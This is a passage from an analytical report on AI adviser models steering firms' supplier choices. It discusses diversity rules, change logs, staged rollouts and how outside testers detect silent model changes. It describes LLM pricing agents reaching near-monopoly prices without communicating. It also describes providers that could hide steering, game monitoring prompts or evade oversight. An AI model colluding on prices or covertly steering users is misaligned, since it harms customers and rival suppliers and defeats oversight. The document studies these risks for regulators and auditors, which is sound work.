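Consulting three advisers costs roughly three times as much as consulting one. The same increase in cost long limited N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that N independent programs cost about N times as much as one. In the running example, each firm would send 600 questions a year instead of 200, which is probably a small expense beside the contracts at stake. Negotiating with three vendors and checking how each handles confidential offers may cost more. The cost per effective adviser gives a better idea of the value. At ρ = 0.4, the firm pays for 1.8 models per effective adviser, and at ρ = 0.78 it pays for about 2.6.

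Combining the answers with software adds little delay, since the models can work at the same time and the firm waits only for the slowest. Referring disagreements to a person takes much longer. At half an hour per case, the 30 to 150 cases in the table would take 15 to 75 hours of a manager's time each year.

Lower accuracy may be the biggest drawback of having several models vote. A firm that replaced the best model in the Colombian study with the 15-model vote would have lost six points of accuracy. This loss matters little in a close choice between two sound suppliers, because either answer is acceptable. A firm could therefore use one model for clear decisions and hold a vote only on close ones, using a fixed rule on price and delivery to tell them apart. If the adviser model decided which choices were close, a steered model could keep the important ones from going to a vote.

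The firm bears all these costs, but most of the protection goes to A's rivals, so the firm has little reason to pay unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator insists.

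## Requiring firms to use different models: rules, costs and evasion

A regulator could require more variety among adviser models in two ways. It could make every firm consult several models before deciding, which would weaken any one model's ability to steer each decision. Or it could cap the share of a market that any one model may advise, which would limit how many decisions that model could steer while still letting each firm rely on a single model.

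### What each rule does to the 400 contracts

With a cap of 25%, the steered model in the running example could advise only 25 of the 100 firms. Each of those firms would still sign four extra contracts with supplier A, so A would gain 100 contracts instead of 400, provided the other 75 firms' models do not also favour A. Under the rule requiring several models, all 100 firms could keep the steered model but would give it only one vote in three.

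| Rule | Extra contracts for A each year |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Three models per firm, where the other two split on half of the close choices | 200 |
| No model advises more than 25% of firms | 100 |
| Both rules together | 50 |
| 25% cap, but the steered model doubles its lean to 4 points | 200 |
| 25% cap, but two "different" products both run on the steered model | 200 |

A cap does not limit the size of the lean. A provider that steers on purpose could double the lean to four points and win back 100 of the 300 contracts it lost to the cap. It would run a greater risk of discovery, because a four-point shift can be detected in 2,450 decisions per group, which 13 firms make in a year. The cap also lets an auditor compare the purchases of the 25 firms with those of 75 similar firms that have other advisers, which is not possible in a monoculture.

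A cap on the number of firms a model may advise ignores the size of those firms. A model that advises the 25 largest firms complies with the cap, but if those firms make 60% of the market's close choices, A still gains 240 contracts. A cap on the model's share of decisions, or of money spent, would avoid this.

Together, the two rules require many more models than either does alone. A 25% cap by itself requires at least four. If each of 100 firms must also consult three models, the firms would hold 300 subscriptions, and since no model could have more than 25 of them, the market would need twelve models. Twelve capable models with separate origins may not exist. The regulator could count each of a firm's three models as a third of an adviser, so that four models would be enough, but then the steered model could vote at 75 firms and A would gain 150 contracts.

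### Proving that two models are different

Both rules fail if the "different" models come from the same source, so a regulator has to know each model's lineage. The vendor of a purchasing product often did not build the model inside it. The law would therefore have to require the developer to disclose the model's lineage to the vendor, and the vendor to report that lineage and any changes it made afterwards to the regulator.

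The European Union probably comes closest to this. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers are supposed to name any earlier model they modified and any model on the market that generated training data for the new one. But the Act doesn't assign any authority to rule on whether two purchasing products count as separate advisers. Developers also guard their training methods as trade secrets. A regulator could receive more detail in confidence and publish only its ruling.

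It could also test the models by putting the same questions to both and comparing their mistakes. This test would have linked the Google and Writer models whose wrong answers were almost identical. Setting the pass mark is harder. Leading models from different companies had error correlations of about 0.4 in the studies described earlier, so a limit of 0.3 would fail most such pairs and a limit of 0.5 would pass them despite their shared mistakes. Passing wouldn't rule out shared steering, because two models can differ on general questions and still both favour supplier A.

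A cap on how many firms may use one model also needs a register of which firms use which model for which decisions, because no firm knows enough about its competitors' models to tell when one has reached its limit. In a market of 100 firms with a cap of one quarter, someone would then have to make the provider refuse its twenty-sixth customer. The provider would presumably keep the most profitable quarter of the market.

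### What regulators ask for now

No jurisdiction appears to require firms to use different AI models. The most detailed official work is by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies and whose reports are not binding. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators that authorities could collect. Its indicators of concentration include each provider's market share and the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones. Its indicators of substitutability, or how easily a firm could replace a service, include the time and cost of switching and the number of competitive providers. To monitor correlated markets, the report also suggests counting how many institutions use each widely used pre-trained model,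 which is almost exactly the count a regulator would need to enforce a cap on the number of firms using the same model.

The Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that fewer than half of those responding collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Few gathered any data on correlated behaviour, and there was little sign that any examined substitutability in depth.

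In British surveys, which offer some of the best public figures, the three most-used model providers accounted for 44% of financial firms' mentions of providers in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. That averages about 15% each, so a 25% cap might not have affected any of them. But a provider's share of mentions may differ a lot from its share of decisions, and the use of language models has grown since 2024.

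In June 2026 the FSB put 12 practices out for consultation in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB describes them as a menu and says it does not seek to influence which technology a firm adopts. Under the twelfth practice, firms should record their dependence on outside providers and, for important and risky uses, prepare an exit strategy, which may include an alternative provider or a way to do the work by hand. This is sensible protection against a provider that fails or withdraws its service. It does little about steering, because a firm that holds an alternative model in reserve does not use it to check current decisions.

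PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version appeared on 15 October 2026, still with 12 practices. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB now advises firms to define when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". None of these changes requires firms to use more than one model.

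*Response to Consultation*, by the American advocacy group Better Markets, argues that practices addressed to individual firms cannot manage a risk that arises only when many firms act alike. This seems right, especially for a cap, which no firm could comply with on its own. The group urges supervisors to monitor the concentration of models across the whole sector, and warns that a menu of voluntary practices may simply endorse whatever a firm was already doing. It also points out that American banking regulators left out generative and agentic AI when they revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026.

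The closest binding rule to a requirement that firms use different models may be the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Before signing a contract for a critical technology service, a firm must assess its dependence on the provider and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different providers. The Act still allows the firm to choose the same provider as other firms.

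### Two precedents: credit ratings and joint audits

Lawmakers have tried to reduce dependence on a few expert judges before. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and before 2008 the largest ones gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. In response, the EU adopted two rules in 2013. Under the first, an issuer that wants a rating for a structured finance instrument (a security backed by a pool of loans) must hire two agencies that work independently. The agencies may not belong to the same group, and the law restricts shared ownership and directors. Under the second, softer rule, an issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, but it may appoint none if it records that decision.

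The softer rule has done little to change the market. S&P, Moody's and Fitch earned about 90% of the EU's rating revenue when it took effect and still do. Many investors accept only ratings from the large agencies, so an issuer that picks a small one may find fewer buyers. An issuer that declines to do so only has to add a note to a file. A duty to "consider" a less common AI model would probably have as little effect.

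The rule on double ratings has more force, but it judges independence by ownership. Two agencies with separate owners can still use similar methods and the same default records. An equivalent test for AI models would pass two separately owned companies that trained their models on answers from the same teacher model.

France has gone further by requiring companies that publish consolidated accounts, which cover a whole group, to appoint two auditors from separate firms. The auditors divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion, so the company can't ignore the second auditor. Supporters credit the rule with keeping medium-sized audit firms in the market for large clients.

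Researchers disagree about whether requiring companies to have two auditors improves audits. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, looked for unusual accounting adjustments that raise reported profit. Every company they compared had two auditors. Companies with one auditor from the four largest international firms made smaller adjustments than companies with none, and those with two made smaller ones still. This result is about the type of auditor, so it cannot show that two auditors are better than one.

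*Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye, Pong and Schatt, 2016) compared France, which requires joint audits, with Britain and Italy, where a single auditor is enough. French companies paid higher fees, even after adjusting for size and complexity, and their accounts were not clearly better in quality. Other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. Denmark dropped a similar rule in 2005.

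In theory, a second auditor might even do harm. Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014) showed that when a large and a small firm audit together, each may leave work to the other. AI models do not do this, but a purchasing manager who sees two models agree may check the contract less carefully.

### Ways around the rules

Nominal compliance means meeting the wording of a rule while leaving the risk it addresses in place. Firms could do this in several ways under either rule on models.

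A firm could subscribe, perhaps unknowingly, to two purchasing products with different names that run on the same model. If the firm takes a majority vote of three and the shared model is the steered one, the two copies outvote the third adviser whenever they agree, and A keeps nearly all of its 400 contracts. The FSB found that when institutions modify a vendor's model, some classify the result as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". Under a rule that relied on such labels, a firm could count a lightly adjusted copy of its existing model as a second adviser. A rule based on lineage would prevent this, as long as the vendor had to report every later change of the model behind the product.

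A firm can evade the rule even more easily by buying a second model and ignoring it. When two models disagree there is no majority, so someone has to choose between them. If the manager always sides with the familiar model, the other one never changes a decision and A gains the full 400 contracts. Settling disagreements by coin toss would cut that gain to 200.

An inspector can detect a firm that runs two models but follows only one from that firm's records alone. Suppose a firm makes 200 close choices a year and its models disagree on 60 of them. If the firm followed the same model in 58 of those 60, it is ignoring the other. The firm could reply that its preferred model is better, but that defence is weak when either supplier would do. A more careful firm could follow the second model on small contracts and its preferred model on large ones, so the inspector should weight the disagreements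 by contract value. The inspector needs a log of each model's answer, recorded before the firm made its decision.

Employees can also get around the rule when their employer complies with it. A buyer whose firm has moved to a less popular model can still paste the two offers into the old one on a phone. If a third of the purchasing decisions at the 75 firms outside the cap go back to the steered model this way, that adds as much business as 25 firms have, and A's gain rises from 100 contracts to 200. The register would still show the model with a quarter of the market. Blocking one website won't help much when the same model is also built into the firm's email or spreadsheet program. Better Markets told the FSB that firms will struggle to keep a complete list of the AI they use as it becomes part of ordinary software.

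### What the rules would cost

Reviewing a vendor's contract and security costs about the same however many questions the firm will ask the model. A firm with 20 close choices a year would therefore pay almost as much to approve two more models as a firm with 2,000. Better Markets warns that standards designed for well-resourced institutions could speed up mergers and so make the financial system less diverse, which would defeat the purpose of requiring different models. The FSB observes that using more providers also makes a firm's systems harder to manage.

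Exempting small firms would reduce protection only slightly. If the exempt firms together make 10% of the market's close choices and all of them use the steered model, A gains 40 contracts through them. A cap burdens small firms less anyway, since each still needs only one model.

The larger drawback of a cap is that it forces some firms to stop using the best model. In the running example, 75 firms would have to switch. This hardly matters when suppliers are closely matched, but firms also ask about choices where one supplier is clearly better. Suppose each firm makes 800 of those choices a year and the substitute model is wrong half a percentage point more often. That adds four mistakes per firm and 300 across the market, which equals the number of contracts the cap keeps from moving to A. If the substitute were wrong three percentage points more often, the market would make 1,800 more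 mistakes.

A mistaken purchase wastes the buyer's money, while a steered close choice mostly moves business from one sound supplier to another. Whether a cap is worthwhile therefore depends on how good the fifth or sixth best model is, and on how much a regulator cares about A's rivals. A regulator could apply the cap only to close choices, but staff would be tempted to call a close case clear.

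### Whether different models would compete

A shared adviser could steer firms toward a particular supplier. It could also lead to high prices, which may be just what its users asked for. Some economists doubt that having firms use different models would restore competition.

The theory behind requiring different models is fairly encouraging. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model two firms that sell the same product. Each uses an algorithm to predict which customers would pay full price, and offers discounts to the rest. Suppose each algorithm is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a customer willing to pay full price has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of getting a discount offer from at least one firm. If the firms use the same algorithm, the chance falls to 20%. A customer who can afford only the discounted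 price gets no affordable offer 4% of the time when errors are independent and 20% of the time when the firms share an algorithm. Jo and colleagues prove that consumers always do worse as the errors become more correlated, as long as both firms follow their algorithms.

They also show when firms would want this. Let θ be the share of customers willing to pay full price, R the profit on a full-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one, and σ the chance that a customer who would pay full price, and sees both prices, buys at the higher one anyway. Firms earn more with correlated algorithms when

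σ < (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1))

With R = 2 and θ = 0.75, the limit is one third. Firms therefore gain from using similar models where customers compare prices carefully, because this protects them from being undercut. Some would accept a less accurate model to match a competitor's. A rule requiring firms to use different models would help consumers in such a market, but the firms would have a strong motive to evade it.

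The experimental evidence is less encouraging. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four AI models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. The models were the cheapest versions from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and gave it a table of recent prices. The models could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee scored each market from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for monopoly profits.

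When all four firms used the same model, the average score was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's negative score came from overpricing, not competition. Its prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, above even the monopoly price, and customers stopped buying. The average score was 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the uniform ones, a difference well within chance.

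Some mixtures were worse than either model alone. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms scored 0.92, the highest of all. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the other models' average opening prices, and both models almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so prices stayed high. An earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

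The exception was the market in which each firm used a different model, which scored 0.02 with an average price of 1.41. With four firms, a 25% cap would require this arrangement. A 50% cap would also allow two firms to use each of two models, and those markets averaged 0.36. A strict cap may therefore help even if a loose one has no effect. But this evidence comes from one combination of four cheap models, run 20 times with one prompt, and three of those runs still ended near monopoly profits. The result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons on only one of Lee's two tests.

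Even a strict national cap can fail to protect local competition, because a model with a small national share could still advise both petrol stations in a town. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two firms, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. A regulator could not apply the 25% cap town by town, because in a market of two firms any model with a single customer already advises half.

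## Public change logs, and how outsiders can check them

A change log is a dated public record of what a provider altered in a model or in the system around it. The dates matter most. Suppose the provider in the running example changed its adviser on 1 July, and the adviser went from recommending supplier A in 50% of close choices to 52% that day. The 100 firms together make about 10,000 close choices in the six months before the change and 10,000 in the six months after, just over the 9,800 per group that the test requires. An analyst with records of those choices and the date of the change could probably find the shift by the end of the year.

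An analyst who doesn't know the date of a change would have to test several possible dates. Testing 12 dates while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% takes about 17,200 decisions per group under the standard correction, or more than ten months of the whole market's records on each side of the change. Silent changes, which a provider makes without telling users, therefore make steering harder to detect even for people who hold all the data.

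### What can change under the same model name

The advice from an AI purchasing product can change while the model's name stays the same. The product's provider may be the company that trained the model or a vendor that built on it, and each controls different parts of the product.

| What changes | How it could favour supplier A | What a useful entry would state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training on text that praises A | Purpose of the training, sources of the data, any new teacher model |
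| Hidden instructions | A new line tells the model to prefer "established" suppliers | The old and the new wording |
| Routing between models | Purchasing questions now go to a cheaper model that prefers A | Which models answer, and which questions each one gets |
| Retrieval sources | The search index drops a directory that lists A's rivals | Sources added, removed or moved up the ranking |
| Tools | A new price lookup covers only A's catalogue | Each tool's owner and the suppliers it covers |
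| Sponsorship | A pays for prominence | Who paid, for what, and in which answers |
| Serving software | A compressed copy of the model settles close cases differently | Models affected and their share of requests |

Every entry should also give the time of the change, the products and regions it reached, and its measured effect on recommendations. The provider is far better placed to measure that effect than its customers. In an afternoon, it can run the same 9,800 made-up supplier questions through both the old and new versions. If each question is 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and each answer is 100, the test costs about $140 at $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written.

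The entry could then show that A's share rose by 2 points, with a margin of error of at most 1.4 points. It should also break the result down by industry and region, so that readers can see a shift that occurs only in some of them.

### What providers publish and what the law requires

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep dated release notes, which mostly list new models, new features and retirements. Since 2024, Anthropic has also published the main hidden instructions for its own Claude apps, but these don't apply to a purchasing product that a vendor builds on Claude with the vendor's own instructions. After its GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes. None of these companies appears to publish how an update shifts recommendations between suppliers.

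Asking a company about a suspected change may not help. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues wrote to several companies about changes they suspected from their own measurements. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

American law requires a public report on a changed model only when the change is substantial. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for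 Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The required reports would reveal little about steering. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says they include the release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses. Large developers also have to report on catastrophic risks, but Goodwin describes these as events such as serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, so moving 400 contracts to supplier A would not come close to qualifying.

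The developer also has considerable influence over what counts as a substantial change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a large developer's published safety framework, which the developer writes itself, must cover when modified models differ enough to require disclosure. The New York law also covers only companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that merely host such models or build applications on them fall outside it. A vendor that builds a purchasing product on another company's model therefore does not have to report rewriting the product's hidden instructions.

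The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers smaller changes but lets developers keep most of the information private. The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories update their technical documentation when a model changes, keep old versions for ten years, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Vendors that build on the model can get part of it. The code encourages signatories to publish the information but doesn't require them to.

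For the most advanced models, signatories also send the AI Office a risk report. They must revise it if a change such as further training or new tools undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models. One of the risks they must assess is harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, which might cover deliberate large-scale steering. Adding a single sentence to a purchasing product's instructions would probably not trigger a public notice under any of these three sets of rules.

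### Early tests from outside

Customers can check a log without the provider's help by questioning the model regularly and comparing its answers over time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) began with an easier check on Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes and many companies host for paying customers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints, each an address at which one company serves one model, gave the same answers as Meta's published weights.

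The test uses about ten answers to each of some two dozen prompts from both the endpoint and Meta's model. It compares two answers position by position and counts the matches. If the endpoint's answers match Meta's less often than answers from the same source match each other, the two models probably differ. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, and each check cost less than $1.

A failure does not prove deception, because the host may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark, or made a software mistake. But some endpoints were further from Meta's model than an entirely different model would have been. The closed models that many firms use as advisers have no published weights, so a tester can only compare their current answers with earlier ones.

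The log-probability method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025 detects changes to a model very cheaply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the five to twenty highest probabilities. These numbers carry much more information than the chosen token. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, and compared the average probabilities in each set of 24 readings with those in the previous 24. Because the numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers counted a difference as a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level and also above a fixed minimum.

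Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one in xAI's 14. Most of the changes remain unconfirmed, and one probably reflected only a new way of splitting text into tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint. The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

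### The border-input method

The newest method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the words that a model returns (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The tester finds border inputs, which are prompts where two or more words tie as the most likely next word, and checks whether the ties last.

First, the tester sets the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and at zero a model should always return its highest-scoring word. The tester then sends many random one-token prompts, three times each. A prompt that produces different first words is a border input. If two words are tied for the highest score, three tries will reveal the tie three times out of four.

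Next, the tester sends each border input 50 times and records which words appear. On later days, the tester sends each input a few more times. If a recorded word no longer appears or a new one does, the model has probably changed.

The method works because a tie is extremely sensitive at low temperature. If two words have scores z₁ and z₂ and the temperature is T, the odds between them are

exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

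Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to about 50.25–49.75, and detecting the change takes about 627,000 answers per group, by the formula from the first section. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to one, so one of the two words almost never appears. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature falls, the test's sensitivity grows without limit if there is a tie and falls to zero if there isn't. Exact ties should be very rare, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in the serving hardware can tip a near-tie either way. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

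The method can make two kinds of error. If k words are equally likely and nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ is the number of answers in the original record and n₂ the number collected later. With two tied words and 50 original answers, the first term is negligible. Ten later answers then give a false alarm at most about once in 500 tests. Three give one as often as one time in four, just as three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

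The second error is missing a change. When an update breaks a two-way tie so that only one word remains, the method misses it only if the other word never appeared among the original 50 answers, and the chance of that is less than one in a quadrillion. An update that leaves the tie intact is invisible on that prompt, so it makes sense to watch several prompts.

In laboratory tests on nine small open models, B3IT scored a slightly altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that used only the model's text output reached 88% for $67 a year. B3IT costs about 16 times as much as log-probability tracking but works on many more endpoints.

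In the field test, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three answers a day to each of up to five prompts. With three answers to each of five prompts, the strict rule would have falsely flagged about three quarters of unchanged endpoints every day, so the researchers averaged the differences across prompts and counted a change only if the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. At the low prices of these endpoints, checking one every hour would cost $0.52 a year.

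Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. One change matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. On 29 January 2026, Together began redirecting requests for a small 2024 model from the French developer Mistral to a larger, entirely different model. Two more changes, at other hosts, involved a DeepSeek model that Together had replaced six days earlier. Those hosts may have made the same swap, but nobody has confirmed it. Chauvin and colleagues offer no explanation for the other five changes.

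Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the leading models that advise businesses, because the endpoints charged an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and most served small or open-weight models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were exceptions. The search found no border inputs on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first word the model produced. The method may work worst on the models that firms rely on most, because many of the most capable models write long hidden reasoning before they answer.

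A one-word prompt also tests only part of a purchasing product. If a vendor routes only purchasing questions to a new model, a prompt like "x" still goes to the old one. A new retrieval source or price lookup doesn't affect the response to a prompt that triggers no search. To detect changes like these, a tester has to ask realistic questions through the vendor's product, and many such products don't let customers set the temperature.

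### What logs would have shown in two cases from 2025

Someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The off-topic replies lasted a few hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. If reviewers write the log's entries, a change that skips review gets no entry. To record such changes, the serving system would have to write an entry whenever the text of the instructions changed, without waiting for approval.

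xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now comment on the wording, but they can't tell whether the published copy is the one in use. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), so this was not a one-off failure.

Neither outside test would have helped much. The altered instructions were for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, so a tester who queried the underlying model through its developer endpoint would have found nothing. Even on the right endpoint, a change lasting a few hours would not have met B3IT's four-day rule and would have made up only a small part of a 24-hour average. Missing such short changes matters less for steering, because a provider that steers 400 extra contracts a year to supplier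 A gains only about one a day and so has to keep the shift in place for months.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving faults that lasted much longer and involved no intent. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that share sharply, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word.

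Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that by 9 September the company's status page listed 5 August as the start of the routing fault.

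A log limited to substantial modifications would have contained none of this, since the models had not changed. A complete log of software deployments would have listed the traffic change of 29 August and the late-August updates, and customers could have compared those dates with their complaints. But Anthropic would have described each change as routine maintenance, because it believed that was what it was doing. Only measurements of the effect on answers would have warned anyone, and the company's were too coarse.

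Outside testers would have struggled too. With 0.8% of requests affected, a tester who sent 15 a day would have had about an 11% chance of hitting an affected one on a given day. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. Some customers therefore got many bad answers while others got none, so one tester's results would have been a poor guide to what others experienced.

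### What a log cannot settle, and how it can fail

Every method described here detects that something changed, but not how the change affects advice. A harmless software upgrade and a new instruction to favour supplier A can set off the same alarm. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer by comparing features of the text, such as its emotional tone. It warns that hidden instructions could shift the overall tone of many responses while each one looks normal. A's extra contracts are hard to spot for the same reason. A tester could use the share of recommendations going to A as the feature, but that would again require 9,800 answers per version, or about $70 at the prices used earlier. A purchasing firm could afford that after an alarm, but not every hour.

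A change log cannot reveal a preference for one supplier that the model has had since launch, because there was no change to record. The shopping-site preferences that Song and colleagues measured may well be of this kind. At launch, a provider could publish how often a new model chooses each competing supplier, but someone would still have to decide how often it should choose each one.

A provider can also comply in name only, with entries such as "improved quality and reliability" that are true but useless. Too many entries also make a log hard to check. If a log has 250 entries a year, one for nearly every working day, an analyst who tests each date needs about 26,000 decisions per group, more than the whole market's close choices in a year. Only about 80 close choices fall between one entry and the next, so the analyst could hardly tell neighbouring changes apart. Including each change's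 measured effect on recommendations would solve this, because the analyst could skip every entry with no reported shift.

Providers can also obstruct outside tests. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise monitoring prompts and answer them from a stored copy, though customers might find out and trust the provider less. A provider can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token checks there impossible, though OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the change.

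A test that compares each day with the day before, as log-probability tracking did in the field, can miss gradual changes. B3IT compares every answer with a fixed original record, so it would eventually detect a long series of small changes. But the tester has to start a new record after each legitimate update, so a provider could add a little more steering with every update.

Detailed logs also create risks. Attackers can use published instructions to see which safeguards to work around, and suppliers can use an entry on a new retrieval source to see where to advertise. A supplier that knew how the adviser searched could reword its product descriptions to match, a tactic that worked in the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues. Competitors could learn from entries about training.

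A provider could limit these harms by immediately publishing the date, type and measured effect of each change, and giving the exact wording only to an auditor. To prevent later rewriting, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the full text that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. An auditor who later receives the text can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the one published on that date. The fingerprint can't prove that the provider was using that text, so the auditor would also need access to the system that runs the model.

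## Releasing updates in stages and letting customers stay on old versions

A change log helps people trace a shift after an update has reached every customer, while a staged rollout lets the provider stop a harmful change when only a few firms have it. The provider releases the update to a growing share of users and checks the results before each increase. Version pinning gives customers the right to stay on a named model version until they choose to move. Staging depends on old versions staying available, because people need both versions to compare them.

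Suppose the provider in the running example has prepared an update that would raise supplier A's share of close choices from 50% to 52%. Before all 100 firms get it, the provider could replay stored questions, run a small pilot, expand in steps, and keep some firms on the old version for comparison.

### Replaying stored questions

Paired replay means putting the same stored questions to two versions of the model and comparing the answers. Each stored question includes the requirements, the two offers and the delivery records as they stood when the question was first asked. Both versions will give the same answer to most questions. Where they differ, a neutral update should move the choice toward supplier A about as often as away from it.

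If d is the share of questions on which the versions disagree and δ is the shift, the test needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. With d = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, that is 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 2,000. The versions would disagree on about 200 of them, with 120 answers moving to A and 80 moving away. Chance alone would produce so uneven a split less than one time in a hundred.

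Without pairing, the test would need 9,800 questions for each version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the saving with the variance of a difference:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The last term measures how much the two versions' answers vary together. Some pairs of offers favour A whichever version answers, and asking both versions the same questions removes that source of noise. In the example, each variance is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.2, so the variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the provider needs a fifth as many questions. The provider also doesn't have to wait for firms to make new purchases. At the token prices used for the change log, putting 2,000 questions to both versions costs about $29.

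The saving shrinks as the versions disagree more often.

| Share of questions on which the versions disagree | Questions needed to detect a 2-point shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 970 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 35% | 6,850 |
| 50% | 9,800 |

Ten per cent is a realistic figure, though probably low. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public questions. With one answer per question from each model, each of the two updates changed 9.4% of answers to knowledge questions from right to wrong or back, along with 16–18% for hard mathematics and 20–24% for following instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had models score research proposals, then swapped in the next version of each model. The swap replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, which means about 22% to 35% of all proposals moved into or out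 of that group. The highest figure came from a new version that gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Even at 35%, a replay would cost about $100.
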